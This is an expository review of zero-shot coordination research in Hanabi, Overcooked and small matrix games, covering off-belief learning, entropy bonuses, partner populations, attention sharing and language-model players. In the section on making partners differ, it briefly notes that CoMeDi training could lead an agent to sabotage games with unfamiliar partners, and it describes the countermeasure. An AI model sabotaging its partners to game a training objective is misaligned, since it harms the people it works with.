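That assumption helps only if both players share it. In one test, Fukushima and colleagues paired a level-1 agent with a level-5 partner. When the level-1 agent played cards that no hint had touched, it failed 19.5 percentage points more often than counting predicted. This is probably because a level-5 partner points out playable cards, so the lack of a hint suggests that a card isn't playable, but the level-1 agent takes hints literally and doesn't infer this. Such plays were only 4% of the total, and across all plays the agent's failure rate was close to the predicted rate.

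The higher levels also move towards one particular convention. Hu and colleagues tested them with a bot that signals playable cards mainly through colour hints and another that uses rank hints. From level 1 to level 4, the score with the colour bot rose steadily from 13.21 to 21.78. With the rank bot, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and then fell to 14.46. Fukushima and Puphal found that players on Hanab Live also treat a colour hint as a signal to play, so the agents' shift towards colour hints happens to suit that community.

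### Rewarding randomness

Forkel and colleagues use ordinary self-play with an unusually large entropy bonus, which rewards agents during training for keeping their choices random. This gets separate training runs to agree without listing symmetries or modelling beliefs. In one of their examples, two players each choose A, B or C at the same time and both receive the score shown.

| | A | B | C |
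| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on A or on B and scores 2, but partners from different runs average 0. Choosing C is always worth 1. If both players choose the three options with probabilities a, b and c, the expected score is

J = 2(a − b)² + 2c − c².

Any chance difference between a and b raises the score, so ordinary training widens the difference. An entropy bonus works against this by adding α times H = −Σ p log p for each player, since H is highest when all options are equally likely. If a and b both start at s and a small probability d moves from B to A, the score rises by 8d², but the entropy bonus falls by about 2αd²/s. The difference therefore dies out if α is greater than 4s. Solving for s gives a threshold of about α = 1.1, which agrees with experiments by Forkel and colleagues, in which agents stopped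 preferring A or B somewhere between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2. Just above the threshold, C is the most likely choice, at about 45%. After training, the agents always take their most likely action, so they play C and score 1 with every partner.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they study has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores separate probabilities for every history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy, finite steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that proof and now present the extension as a conjecture. The evidence for neural networks is experimental.

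In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. In the five-player game, α = 0.08 raised the cross-play score from 0.32 to 21.27, or to 23.59 with a different network design. One two-player training run took a little over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

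### When randomness gets in the way

A bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary choices can also prevent useful ones. Forkel and colleagues tested the cat–dog game with a penalty of 3 or 8 points for showing the pet, and let either player end the game for 1 point. If Bob always guesses after seeing the pet and is right with probability q, showing it scores an average of 20q − 10 points, minus the penalty. With a penalty of 3, this beats ending the game when q is above 0.70, and agents trained with a strong bonus learned to show the pet. With a penalty of 8, q must be above 0.95. The strong bonus kept Bob from being that accurate, so Alice ended the game for 1 point, although showing the pet would have scored 2 if Bob always guessed correctly. With a weaker bonus, the agents went back to incompatible light codes.

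Strong randomness can also make agents overlook an option that stands out. In another of the researchers' games, both players score 3 if they choose A together, 3 if they choose B together and 2 if they choose C together. While the agents still choose almost at random, A and B score better on average than C. The agents therefore learn to choose A and B equally often and average 1.5, although always choosing C would score 2. The lever game has the same structure, so agents trained this way should end up choosing at random among the nine levers and average 0.11, compared with 0.9 for other-play.

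A larger failure comes from Yokai, a cooperative memory game. In the standard game, sixteen cards in four colours lie face down in a square. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a card in the layout. The players may not talk, and they win by gathering each colour into a connected group. They have to track what they have seen, what their partner has seen and where every card has gone since.

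Chirra and colleagues reprint these average scores for a nine-card version with perfect memory.

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| IPPO with a strong entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The entropy bonus helps, but a large gap remains between self-play and cross-play scores. Forkel and colleagues closed the gap by raising the bonus further, but only at values so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. With imperfect memory, other-play agents scored zero even with the partners they had trained with, while human pairs averaged 5.7 over 25 games. These methods therefore have trouble learning Yokai at all, even with familiar partners.

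### Using a partner's attention

Avoiding arbitrary choices does not help when a game requires one. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem with a simple card game in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players look at the same five cards for seven steps, then each privately chooses one, and they score 1 point if they match. In other-play training, each player sees the colours and positions in a different random arrangement, so rules such as "choose red" or "choose the leftmost card" do not work. No card stands out as the 0.9 lever did. Other-play agents matched about one time in five, the rate expected by chance, even with their training partners. A strong entropy bonus did not raise cross-play above chance at any setting.

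Two people could solve this by watching each other's eyes, and the researchers built a rough equivalent called MATE. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a set of weights over the parts of the image it is using. At every step the agent receives its partner's previous map, converted to its own arrangement of the cards. An additional training loss,

L = −Σ q(e) log p(e), summed over the objects e,

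is low when the agent puts its attention on the objects its partner is about to attend to. Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) is larger the sooner the partner will attend to it. Within a few steps, both agents usually settle on the same card.

MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Benintendi and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Agents matched only at chance without the partner's map or without the additional loss. Without other-play's random arrangements, they matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with partners from other runs. MATE also had the highest cross-play score in a foraging game in which two agents must collect apples together, because it helped them agree on which apple to go for.

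In Demo Cook Simple, one of the OvercookedV2 layouts, MATE averaged 132 points in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play and 125 for a strong entropy bonus. The advantage is modest, and the researchers note that the two cooks' fields of view overlap for only about 262 of the 400 timesteps. Gessler and colleagues had measured only 47 points for other-play in the same layout. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to showing each agent a view centred on itself instead of a map with fixed coordinates. With the map, agents could form conventions about particular positions, and shuffling the ingredients did not disturb those conventions.

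MATE requires software that identifies the relevant objects during training and a partner that transmits an attention map. People can't transmit such a map, though eye tracking might provide a substitute. The researchers tested MATE only with AI partners.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with people

The results in Hu and colleagues' off-belief learning paper include an exception to their claim that better cross-play had translated directly into better play with human-like partners. Other-play agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play and 8.55 with a clone of human players, while level-1 agents averaged 20.85 and 13.56. The other-play runs had all settled on using rank hints to mark playable cards, a convention that did not suit the clone.

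Chirra and colleagues tested more recent agents with the human proxies from the Hanabi challenge.

| Method | Inter-seed cross-play | With the human proxies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPPO | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| IPPO with a strong entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 |

The three methods whose runs agree well rank in the opposite order with the proxies from their order in cross-play. Their scores differ by less than 0.7 points in cross-play and by about eight with the proxies. So once separate runs agree, a slightly higher cross-play score is a poor predictor of how well an agent will do with human-like partners. The two off-belief agents also use different learning algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show that extra levels do harm. Ordinary IPPO's scores vary so much between runs that its lead over the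 high-entropy version may be due to chance.

Separate training runs can arrive at the same convention because of anything they share, including the learning algorithm. A strong entropy bonus leads them to one convention, but not necessarily one that people use. Off-belief learning starts from the literal content of hints, which the rules fix for every player, and then adds the inference that a partner hints for a reason. People probably start in much the same way, which would explain why this method does best of the four.

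Its score with the proxies depends on the test. Dizdarević and colleagues reported 21.04 for level 4 on the challenge's original leaderboard, while Chirra and colleagues reported 19.70 in their November 2026 evaluation. Both used agents released by Hu and colleagues and counted lost games as zero. Dizdarević and colleagues ran 1,000 games through their server, while Chirra and colleagues averaged over four agents, with 1,024 games per pairing. The proxies may also have differed, since their average self-play score was 22.76 in the original paper and 23.80 in the later one. The 1.34-point difference between the level 4 scores could come from the choice of agents, the proxies or both, so comparing methods within one evaluation is safer than comparing them across the two.

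Other-play averaged 13.91 on the original leaderboard, with a median of 19, so at least half of its games went fairly well and many very low scores pulled the average down. One would expect this if its conventions overlap with those of the proxies in some situations and clash in others.

Even level-4 off-belief agents averaged only 5.19 points with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the beginners' level of the H-group system. An agent that reads hints literally and assumes they have a purpose still cannot tell which of several touched cards is the focus, or when a hint means "save" instead of "play". It can learn such rules from records of play or a written description, but cannot derive them from the game alone.

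## Training with varied partners and adapting to the one at hand

Agents from separate training runs tend to develop different habits. Researchers can use these differences by training many agents separately and then training one more to play well with all of them. This requires no records of human games, and it gives the final agent practice with behaviour that a copy of itself would never show.

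### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed the best-known method of this kind, fictitious co-play, and tested it in Overcooked. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent.
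2. Freeze these 96 partners. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, giving it a random partner from the 96 in each game.

If P is the set of partners, the new agent approximates

π* = argmax_π (1/|P|) Σ J(π, p), summed over all partners p in P.

The agent learns a best response to a set of partners instead of to a single clone of human players. Partners trained from different seeds have different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a counter, and early versions of them stand in for less skilled players. Saving these early versions requires no extra training.

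The early versions mattered most. The agent and a human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. When the researchers trained the agent with only the finished version of each partner, the average fell to 4.7. An agent trained with all three versions from four self-play runs averaged 8.4, so training with 12 partners of mixed skill worked better than training with 32 good ones. Adding runs beyond 32 made almost no difference, and the average with 128 runs was 10.8.

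People spend much of the game standing still, which may partly explain this. Strouse and colleagues note that agents trained only with competent, constantly moving partners have no experience with a partner who stands still. An agent that has practised with untrained networks has often had to work around a partner that does nothing useful.

### The trial with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five standard layouts, and earned 10 cents for every soup. Their partners were fictitious co-play agents, a version trained without the early partners, self-play agents, best responses to a clone of human players, and agents from a group of 32 that had trained with each other. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they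 preferred and how strongly.

Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and they did at least as well as the others in every layout. Participants also preferred these agents to all the others, though the preference was clear over self-play (p < 0.001) and only just significant over the best response to a clone (p = 0.047).

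The recorded games suggest why people got on with the fictitious co-play agents. These agents moved in 35% of timesteps, more than any other agent, probably because they got stuck behind their partners less often. In layouts with two pots, they used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. A participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around them and others "seemed to get 'stuck'".

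The comparison with human data was not very demanding, because the researchers had recorded only five human games per layout and used half of that data for the clone they tested with. Their result shows that varied artificial partners can be more useful than a very small human dataset, but leaves open how they compare with a large one.

Fictitious co-play does much worse in Hanabi. On the original leaderboard of the Hanabi challenge, it averaged 14.01 points with the two-player human proxies, about the same as other-play and far below level-4 off-belief learning. A population of self-play agents may contain dozens of conventions but not the one a human partner uses. Strouse and colleagues had warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

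### Making the partners more different

Self-play runs with different seeds can still turn out much alike, so later methods deliberately push the partners apart.

Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, which Zhao, Song and colleagues published in 2023, rewards the population for variety. At each state s, one can average the policies of n partners,

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s),

and measure the entropy of the average, H(π̄) = −Σ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s). Suppose eight agents come to a fork. If all eight go left, the entropy is zero. If four always go left and four always go right, it is log 2, or about 0.69. But it is also 0.69 if every agent tosses a coin, although those eight agents are identical. Zhang and colleagues measure diversity by subtracting the average entropy of the individual policies, which gives 0.69 for the divided group and zero for the coin-tossers.

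CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, uses scores instead of actions to make partners differ. It trains each new partner to score well in self-play but badly with the partners already in the population, which pushes it towards a convention incompatible with theirs. An agent could achieve this by sabotaging any game in which it recognises a partner other than itself. To discourage that, the training includes games that begin with a mixture of partners and continue in self-play.

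A third way to vary the partners is to change what they are rewarded for. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which Yu and colleagues tested with 60 volunteers, gives partners hidden reward functions that differ from the game's own. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes these functions as a model of human biases. A partner might, for example, be rewarded so much for handling dishes that it neglects the onions. The main agent is still trained to maximise the real score, so it has to compensate for such preferences.

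All these methods produce a fixed list of partners. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model that can generate new ones. Their method, GAMMA, starts from recorded games, which can come from simulated partners or from people. An encoder network q compresses each game into 16 numbers, z, that summarise how the player behaved. A decoder network p then predicts the player's actions from z and the game so far. Training lowers

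L = −E[ Σ log p(aₜ | z, τₜ) ] + β · D_KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is the cloning loss from earlier with z added, so one network can imitate many styles. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a randomly drawn z can produce a plausible player. If one code produces a cook who fetches onions and another produces a cook who washes the dishes, a code between them may produce a mix of the two styles that nobody recorded. GAMMA draws a new z for every training game and trains an agent to play with the resulting partner.

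The researchers can also use a few human games to adapt the model to human play. They fine-tune the model on those games, compute the average code z̄ that the encoder gives them, and sample training partners from around z̄ instead of from the whole distribution.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people from Prolific in one-minute games. They used Counter Circuit and a harder variant, Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores. "Direct" means the agent trained with the listed partners themselves or, for human games, with a clone.

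| Source of the training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population, aimed at human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

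GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though its gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant. When trained only on human games, GAMMA did worse than a plain clone in the harder kitchen. Four of the published p-values are below 10⁻⁶⁰, which is hard to reconcile with 80 people playing about nine short games each. The averages are therefore a better guide than the significance tests.

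The CoMeDi row also shows that the generative model can blend the playing styles in its data but can't produce one that is missing. None of the CoMeDi partners had learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, so the model never produced a partner that used them, and the final agent played poorly with people.

Participants' ratings mostly followed the scores, with two exceptions. They thought well of the CoMeDi agent in Counter Circuit, where its score was middling. In the harder kitchen, they rated the GAMMA agent trained on human games above the best response to a clone, although the GAMMA agent had scored lower.

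### Changing the kitchen instead

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agents trained by ordinary self-play, but in a new layout every game. The software takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters the pots, dispensers and serving areas along them, and sometimes rotates the result. It always leaves at least one of each item within reach, so every kitchen is workable. It can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts, and the researchers excluded the original five from training.

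Training in many kitchens helps an agent work with new partners, even though it only ever plays with itself. The researchers explain that an agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a route, such as walking to the third square and pressing the button, which stops working when the pots move. An agent trained in many kitchens has to learn what the job consists of, and this knowledge is still useful when a partner forces it off its usual route. The result also fits the state-coverage explanation of Overcooked failures, since random kitchens put an agent into many different situations.

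In a small grid game, two agents score by standing on different green squares, one above them and one below. Agents trained together in self-play settle into a fixed choice of which one goes up, but agents from different training runs clash. A fictitious co-play agent can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but it fails once the squares move. Agents trained on random positions reached 93.1% of the maximum reward with new partners in an arrangement they had never seen. Perfect play would reach 95.5%, because walking to the squares takes time.

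In the human trial, 40 people played Counter Circuit and 40 played Coordination Ring. Jha and colleagues compared their cross-environment agents with agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner makes some of its moves at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. The cross-environment agents had never trained in either kitchen, while the other agents had. They scored significantly higher than the fictitious co-play agents but lower than the E3T agents.

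In the ratings, however, participants found the cross-environment agents the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating. They also bumped into these agents least often. A version with some extra training in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher overall than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents give way to people more readily, which is pleasant but loses points when the person has a poor plan.

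### Varying both

In a first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner moves to their training, and the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combined variation made learning so noisy that the agents needed larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later got it to work. They trained partners by self-play in random kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions as in fictitious co-play, and then trained a new agent with these partners in random kitchens. They also gave the new agent an extra task, which was to predict the next state of the game. The training loss for this task is

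L_pred = −E[ log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ],

where zₜ is the network's summary of the game so far and aₜ is the agent's own action. The kitchen's next state depends on what both cooks do, so the agent can only predict it well by anticipating its partner. Without this task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

Each of the 73 participants played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, cross-environment self-play and PACE, a method that rewards agents during training for identifying their partner. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less. The trial did not include GAMMA or E3T, although E3T had outscored cross-environment self-play in the earlier trial with people.

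### Blocking parts of the usual plan

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get some of the benefit of new kitchens without building any. They pick a state s̃ from recorded play and penalise the training partner for coming near it:

R̃ = R − α / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε).

Here R is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner behaves as if something were in the way, although the kitchen has not changed, and finds a different route or division of labour. The main agent trains half the time with such partners and half the time with copies of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and is not given the state its partner is avoiding.

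A partner that can't go near the dishes will never serve a soup, so an agent learns little from it. The researchers therefore estimate ΔV, the value a pair would lose if a state were blocked, and choose which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). Training starts with β at zero, which makes every state equally likely to be chosen, and gradually raises it to 1. If blocking a patch of floor lowers the value by 0.5 and blocking the dishes lowers it by 5, the patch of floor is about 90 times as likely to be blocked once β reaches 1.

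State-blocking's advantage is largest in a game with many equally good plans. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and score the most if each goes to a different destination, which they can do in 4! = 24 ways. State-blocking agents averaged 957 with partners from other training runs. Fictitious co-play came second with 236, although every method scored above 940 in self-play. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, state-blocking agents averaged 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for the next best method, fictitious co-play. In Coordination Ring, they averaged 316, compared with 175 for the next best, cross-environment self-play.

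Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games in all five layouts without telling them which agent was which. State blocking had the highest average score in every layout, the fewest collisions per soup and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The other methods included fictitious co-play, MEP, GAMMA, E3T and cross-environment self-play, making this the broadest human comparison of the methods in this group. But these other methods may not have been at their strongest. Fictitious co-play had 30 million training steps, compared with the billion Strouse and colleagues had used, and Kang and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method for each environment.

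### Working out what the partner is doing

An agent trained with many partners may not adapt to any of them. It may have learned a single way of playing that works tolerably with everyone, or it may ignore its partner altogether, as Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *NestRL*. Another line of research therefore has the agent explicitly infer what its partner is trying to do.

Wu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Too Many Cooks* (2021), where an agent uses Bayesian inference to judge which subtask another cook is currently working on. For a single partner and a list of possible subtasks g, the update after each action is

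P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · P(aₜ | sₜ, g).

The last factor is the probability that a partner working on subtask g would take action a in state s. A common choice is P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a)), where Q_g is the value of the action for finishing the subtask and β reflects how reliably the partner picks good actions.

Suppose one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The partner stands halfway between the onions on the left and the dishes on the right, and the agent considers them equally likely to be going for either. Someone going for a dish steps right 70% of the time and left 10%, and someone going for an onion does the reverse. (These rates are invented for illustration.) The partner steps right. The probability that they are going for a dish is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, and a second step right raises it to 98%, so the agent can fetch the onion.

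The answer can be wrong if the list of subtasks is incomplete. For example, the partner may have stepped right just to let the agent pass. If the agent gives this possibility a third of the initial probability, and someone making way steps right half the time, then the first step raises the probability of "dish" to only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.5), or about 54%. Liang and colleagues likewise criticize Bayesian methods for needing a list of possible partner policies in advance.

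Neural networks can learn their own summary of a partner during the game, which removes the need for a list but makes the summary harder to inspect. In the agent built by Zhang and colleagues, the summary turned out to include the partner's skill level. A simple classifier that reads the network's internal state could identify whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The researchers applied the same classifier to games with people. The participants it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. The agent also predicted people's next movements better than chance, and most accurately in the highest-scoring games.

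The agent acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring position, the upper pot has two onions, the nearer pot on the right has one, and the agent holds another. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the last one to the partner. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to turn to the upper pot instead, so that at least one soup starts cooking. To check that this was not an isolated case, Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's choices in states it had visited with partners of all three levels. In all five layouts, its choices depended on the partner more than chance would explain.

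Using such a summary directly has been less successful. When Liang and colleagues gave their agent the code z for its current partner, it learned faster at first but got worse with longer training. Ahmad and colleagues use a more structured approach, in which a high-level policy chooses among learned skills and a low-level policy carries them out. An additional reward makes each skill look similar across partners and different from the other skills. They report better results than population-based methods, but only with simulated partners and human proxies.

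### When the person adapts too

In the discussion so far, the partner has a hidden style or goal that stays fixed while the agent gathers evidence about it. But people change their behaviour in response to the agent, so the agent's actions alter what it is trying to learn.

Two cooks who both adapt can repeatedly fail to coordinate. Suppose a dish requires one ingredient from each cook, and they start on different recipes. If each switches to the recipe the other just tried, they still don't match. If each independently switches with probability s, they match on the next attempt only when exactly one switches. This happens with probability 2s(1 − s), which is at most one half. But if one cook always stays and the other always switches, they match every time. The pair needs a leader and a follower, and the game doesn't assign these roles.

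Two adaptive agents trained together develop private signals, so they can still fail with unfamiliar partners. In a version of Overcooked with three recipes, Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained together succeeded in every game with their own partner but in only 19% of games with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned the same recipe.

Their alternative, NestRL, trains agents in layers and freezes each layer before starting the next:

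- **Level 0** partners are hand-written. Each sticks to one recipe whatever happens.
- **Level 1** agents train with several level-0 partners without knowing which one they have, so they learn to adapt.
- **Level 2** is the final agent. It trains with several level-1 agents, and so with partners that react to what it does.

The arrangement resembles the levels of hinters and receivers in Hanabi, but stops at the second level. In the formal model, an interactive POMDP, the agent is uncertain about both the state of the kitchen and how its partner reasons. NestRL approximates this model through training, without calculating beliefs.

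Without being programmed to, level-1 agents learned to wait, and in 85.5% of games they committed to a recipe only after their partner had. Level-2 agents learned to go first, which they did in 79.6% of games, and when they led, the level-1 partner took up their recipe 84% of the time. In another set of tests, where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent also learned to check what its partner could use, often by picking up one ingredient and holding it to see how the partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use it, the agent switched to something else in 61% of cases.

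The researchers also applied the layered training to five existing types of adaptive agent. Those agents had succeeded in about 95% of games with fixed partners. With unfamiliar partners that adapted back, they succeeded in 35% to 56% of games under their original training and 68% to 92% under the layered training. The NestRL network's success rate rose from 63% to 82%, so the order of training appears to matter more than the design of the network.

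Biswas and colleagues also proved that layered training never produces arbitrary signals if the level-0 partners use none. The proof assumes that at every level some policy plays perfectly with all the partners below it, and that training finds the best policy. An agent that fails in 18% of games doesn't meet those conditions, so evidence that it avoids arbitrary signals has to come from experiments.

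In the human trial, 25 people each played two rounds of five games with a NestRL agent and two with PACE. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose from game to game within a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56) and felt less time pressure with it. They also rated it somewhat more proactive, but not significantly so. The trial used PACE with its original training. In simulation, PACE with layered training did as well as NestRL, so the difference in the human trial probably reflects the training more than the network. The trial is small and covers only one kitchen, in which both cooks must contribute to every dish.

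### Whether simulated partners cover real people

Nearly every method in this section assumes that people play like one of the simulated partners, or somewhere between them. This can't be checked directly because nobody has a list of the ways people play. Strouse and colleagues saw results level off beyond 32 training runs, but that doesn't show that the simulated partners cover how people play. More runs of the same algorithm may just keep producing the same kinds of cook.

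Measured diversity does not reliably predict how well an agent plays with people either. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of the partners in Counter Circuit as 0.38 under fictitious co-play, 0.37 under MEP and 0.49 under CoMeDi. In the same kitchen, people in Liang and colleagues' trial averaged 26 points with the fictitious co-play agent, 76 with the MEP agent and 57 with the CoMeDi agent. The two research teams trained their populations separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the amount.

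Liang and colleagues plotted the codes of human and simulated games on a two-dimensional map and concluded that simulated populations may leave parts of human play uncovered. Such maps distort distances, so the scores agents earned with people are better evidence. Steering the generative model towards human games raised the average score with people from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the harder kitchen, though the second difference is within the margin of error. Human data should add little if simulated partners already cover human play completely, and in these kitchens it added a modest amount.

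In human trials, agents trained with simulated partners played short games of Overcooked with people better than ordinary self-play agents did. The trials agree on little else. Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play beat a best response to a clone, while Liang and colleagues found the reverse, by 53.5 to 26.2 in one kitchen and 85.3 to 34.4 in the other. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play runs instead of 32, but in the original tests with a proxy that change reduced the score by only about 1.5 soups out of 10.6. Results from games between programs also conflict. Jha and colleagues reported better cross-play for cross-environment self-play than for fictitious co-play across the standard kitchens, while Kang and colleagues measured 52 and 107 points respectively in Counter Circuit. A method's rank evidently depends a good deal on who implements it and how long they train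 it.

The participants are also a narrow sample. Most came from Prolific, and in the trial by Liang and colleagues 83% were under 38 and about half called themselves novices at Overcooked. They played for about a minute at a time, usually in one or two kitchens, and their scores rose over the session as they got used to the game and its agents. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have adapted to strategies the agents already knew. A person who drops their own plan and follows the agent's will raise the team's score even if no simulated partner ever played the way that person first intended to. This is one reason researchers have begun to measure how much each player's work depends on the other's.

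## Language models as players and as writers of strategies

The agents described so far begin with no knowledge of their game, and most of them learn only by playing it. Large language models, by contrast, have already been trained on a large amount of human writing, which may include Hanabi strategy guides. Researchers have used these models either to choose each move from a description of the position or to write a program before the game, which then plays without the model's help. The two methods give very different results, so a score for "language models" means little unless the method is also stated.

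### Models that choose each move

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the first method in Hanabi with 17 models. Each team had two to five players, all separate copies of the same model. Most models played ten games at each team size with each of the two main prompts, and points scored before a loss still counted. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available.

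The researchers compared three prompts:

- **Watson** describes the visible cards, tokens, lives and discards, and what hints have directly told each player.
- **Sherlock** adds a list, kept by the game software, of the colours and ranks that each card could still have. It also gives strategy advice and asks the model to work out probabilities before moving.
- **Mycroft** removes the software's list. The model has to write its own notes on what every player knows, and it gets them back on its next turn.

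With Watson, models that reason at length before answering generally averaged above 13 points, and the others below 10. Sherlock raised the scores of most of the reasoning models but lowered those of all but one of the others, because these models often mishandled the probabilities and lost their lives early. With Sherlock, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 points with three players and 17.4 with four. o3 outscored it by 0.5 points with two players, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each outscored it by 0.2 with five. Ramesh and colleagues compared these scores with those from 80,699 games that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, and found that the best models reached about the 25th percentile.

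Many of the errors were unrelated to conventions. One model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, and gave the reason that this would add three points. GPT-4o repeated hints its partners had already received. Mistral Medium 3 tended to use up all the hint tokens and then play or discard at random. Some models rated one move highest but chose another.

The models also had trouble keeping track of the game. Replacing the software's list with the model's own notes lowered o3's score by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, and o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7. In five-player games, o4-mini compared the notes with the software's record and rated them 0.46 out of 1 for Grok-3-mini and 0.25 for itself. Because o4-mini was judging its own notes, the exact figures may be somewhat unreliable, though it evidently did not favour them.

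Mixed teams played surprisingly well. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, without the collapse in score that is common when self-play agents are paired with unfamiliar partners. Perhaps both models had learned from human text to read hints in the same ordinary ways. However, this was only one pair of models, and both were weak enough that mistakes in tracking the game could hide a conflict between their conventions.

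Dizdarević and colleagues had already tested a language model with their human proxies in 2025. In the two-player game, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the H-group conventions, but the median was zero with either prompt. With three players it averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, narrowly ahead of the other entries, which did not include off-belief learning. Each setting had only 100 games, and a lost game counted as zero. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, the same model averaged 14.2 in two-player games, but it played with a copy of itself, and points from lost games counted. Newer models have beaten the 2025 result by writing programs, which average up to 19.34 points with bots from the same challenge.

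### Signals that only seem natural

Hanabi is too complicated to show exactly why two models fail together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses nine much smaller problems. One is the cat–dog game with its original payoffs, in which showing the pet is worth a safe 5 points and the light has no agreed meaning.

Although the researchers told the models that they would play with independent partners, most still used the light, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then turned the light on for a cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, reasoned that "on" naturally meant a dog. Some models turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the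 safe solution, which was to show the pet as Alice and decline to guess from a light as Bob.

The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from showing the pet about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it now turned on the light for either animal. It behaved as if its copy would naturally use the same code, but it had no consistent code.

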